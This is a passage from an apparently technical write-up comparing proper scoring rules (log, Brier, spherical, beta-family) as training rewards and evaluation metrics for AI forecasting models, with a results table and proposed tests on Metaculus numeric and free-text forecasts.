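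Two of the rules were the log score and the Brier score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. The other two belong to the beta family, in which a weight function $w$ determines where on the probability scale errors matter most. If a forecaster believes $b$ and reports $p$, the expected loss compared with an honest report is

$$\int_b^p (x-b)\,w(x)\,dx.$$

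A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. The Beta(2,8) rule puts most of its weight on low probabilities, peaking at 12.5%, and the Beta(8,8) rule puts most of its weight near 50%.

The table gives the test results. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. AUC measures how well forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

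| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
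| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training on any of the rules improved the Brier score, and the choice among the top four rules made much less difference than training itself. The Brier scores for those four rules span 0.0032, while the untrained model scored 0.018 worse than the fourth.

Each column scores the same forecasts in a different way. Switching from the log score to the Brier score swaps the top two models and leaves the others in the same order, but those two differ by only 0.0005 under the Brier score, which is too small to mean much. The main comparison used only one trained model per scoring rule. In repeat runs of the log and Brier training with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance changed from seed to seed.

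The choice of score has more effect on how large the gaps look. The Beta(8,8) model achieved 61% of the best model's improvement over the untrained one under the Brier score, but only 11% under the log score. Judged by the Brier score alone, this reward would seem to work reasonably well.

The weight function probably explains much of this. With the Beta(8,8) reward, the expected loss is about 0.0005 for saying 20% when the true chance is 5%, but about 50 times larger, 0.026, for saying 65% when the true chance is 50%. The reward therefore did little to train the model to distinguish unlikely events from very unlikely ones, and most of the events in the data didn't happen. This model also wrote the longest replies, averaging about 2,700 tokens compared with about 360 for the spherical one, so the models didn't use equal amounts of computation.

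The paper also uses a statistical model of the forecasts to split the improvement into less bias, more information and less noise. The Brier-trained copy gained the most information, while the log-trained copy had the least noise, and this difference held up in the three-seed repeat. Averaging several runs removes noise but can't add information, so the choice of reward may depend on how the forecasts are used. A developer whose bot combines many forecasts might prefer the Brier-trained copy, and one who uses a single forecast might prefer the log-trained copy.

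These results cover one base model and yes/no questions. With only two outcomes, every score depends on a single stated probability. Forecasts of numbers and names can differ in more ways, so the choice of score could matter more for them.

### Open-ended forecasts under several scores

Accuracy and the repaired Brier score rank the models differently on the 302 free-text questions that Chandak and colleagues used to test OpenForecaster. This can happen whenever models differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. For example, if one model is right 20% of the time and always states 50% confidence, while another is right 15% of the time and always states 15%, the less accurate model has the better repaired score, 0.02 against −0.05.

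The numeric results of OpenEstimate and *Context is Key* also looked different when wins or ranks replaced average scores. But neither comparison shows whether two proper scores would give different results on the same open-ended forecasts.

A test of this would score one set of forecasts under several rules. The numeric half would need no new forecasts, because Metaculus already holds the complete curves that its bots and professionals submitted. It often shares data with researchers, who could calculate the CRPS and the scaled CRPS for the 27 numeric questions from spring 2026 and compare them with the log score.

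The comparison would help explain the bots' lead on numeric questions. Spikes on whole numbers gain almost nothing under CRPS, so a lead that came from spikes would mostly disappear. If the bots' curves were too narrow, their lead would instead grow, because CRPS penalizes overconfidence less than the log score does.

Large errors would also count differently under CRPS. Metaculus describes an open-source bot, nostreambot, that lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units. CRPS rescaled to the question's range can't exceed 1 for any forecast within that range, so a mistake like this could outweigh only a limited number of good forecasts. The rankings could change if some bots are usually accurate but occasionally make a serious mistake.

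The free-text half could use the format of *FutureSim*, in which an agent names up to five outcomes with probabilities. Researchers could score each whole list with the list score and its top entry alone with the repaired Brier score, then grade everything again with a second judge. They could also turn the lists into forecasts on closed questions by adding up the probabilities that belong to each option. A list written to do well under one rule may not be honest under another, so the forecasters would have to know beforehand which score counts, or else report honestly without a prize.

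Two models with nearly equal scores will often swap ranks by chance under a new scoring rule. To tell chance from a real effect, researchers could resample the questions many times and check how often each pair changes order. A change that appears in almost every sample would show that the choice of scoring rule matters. The training experiment used 965 yes/no questions, which suggests that a few dozen numeric questions would be too few to detect a small effect.
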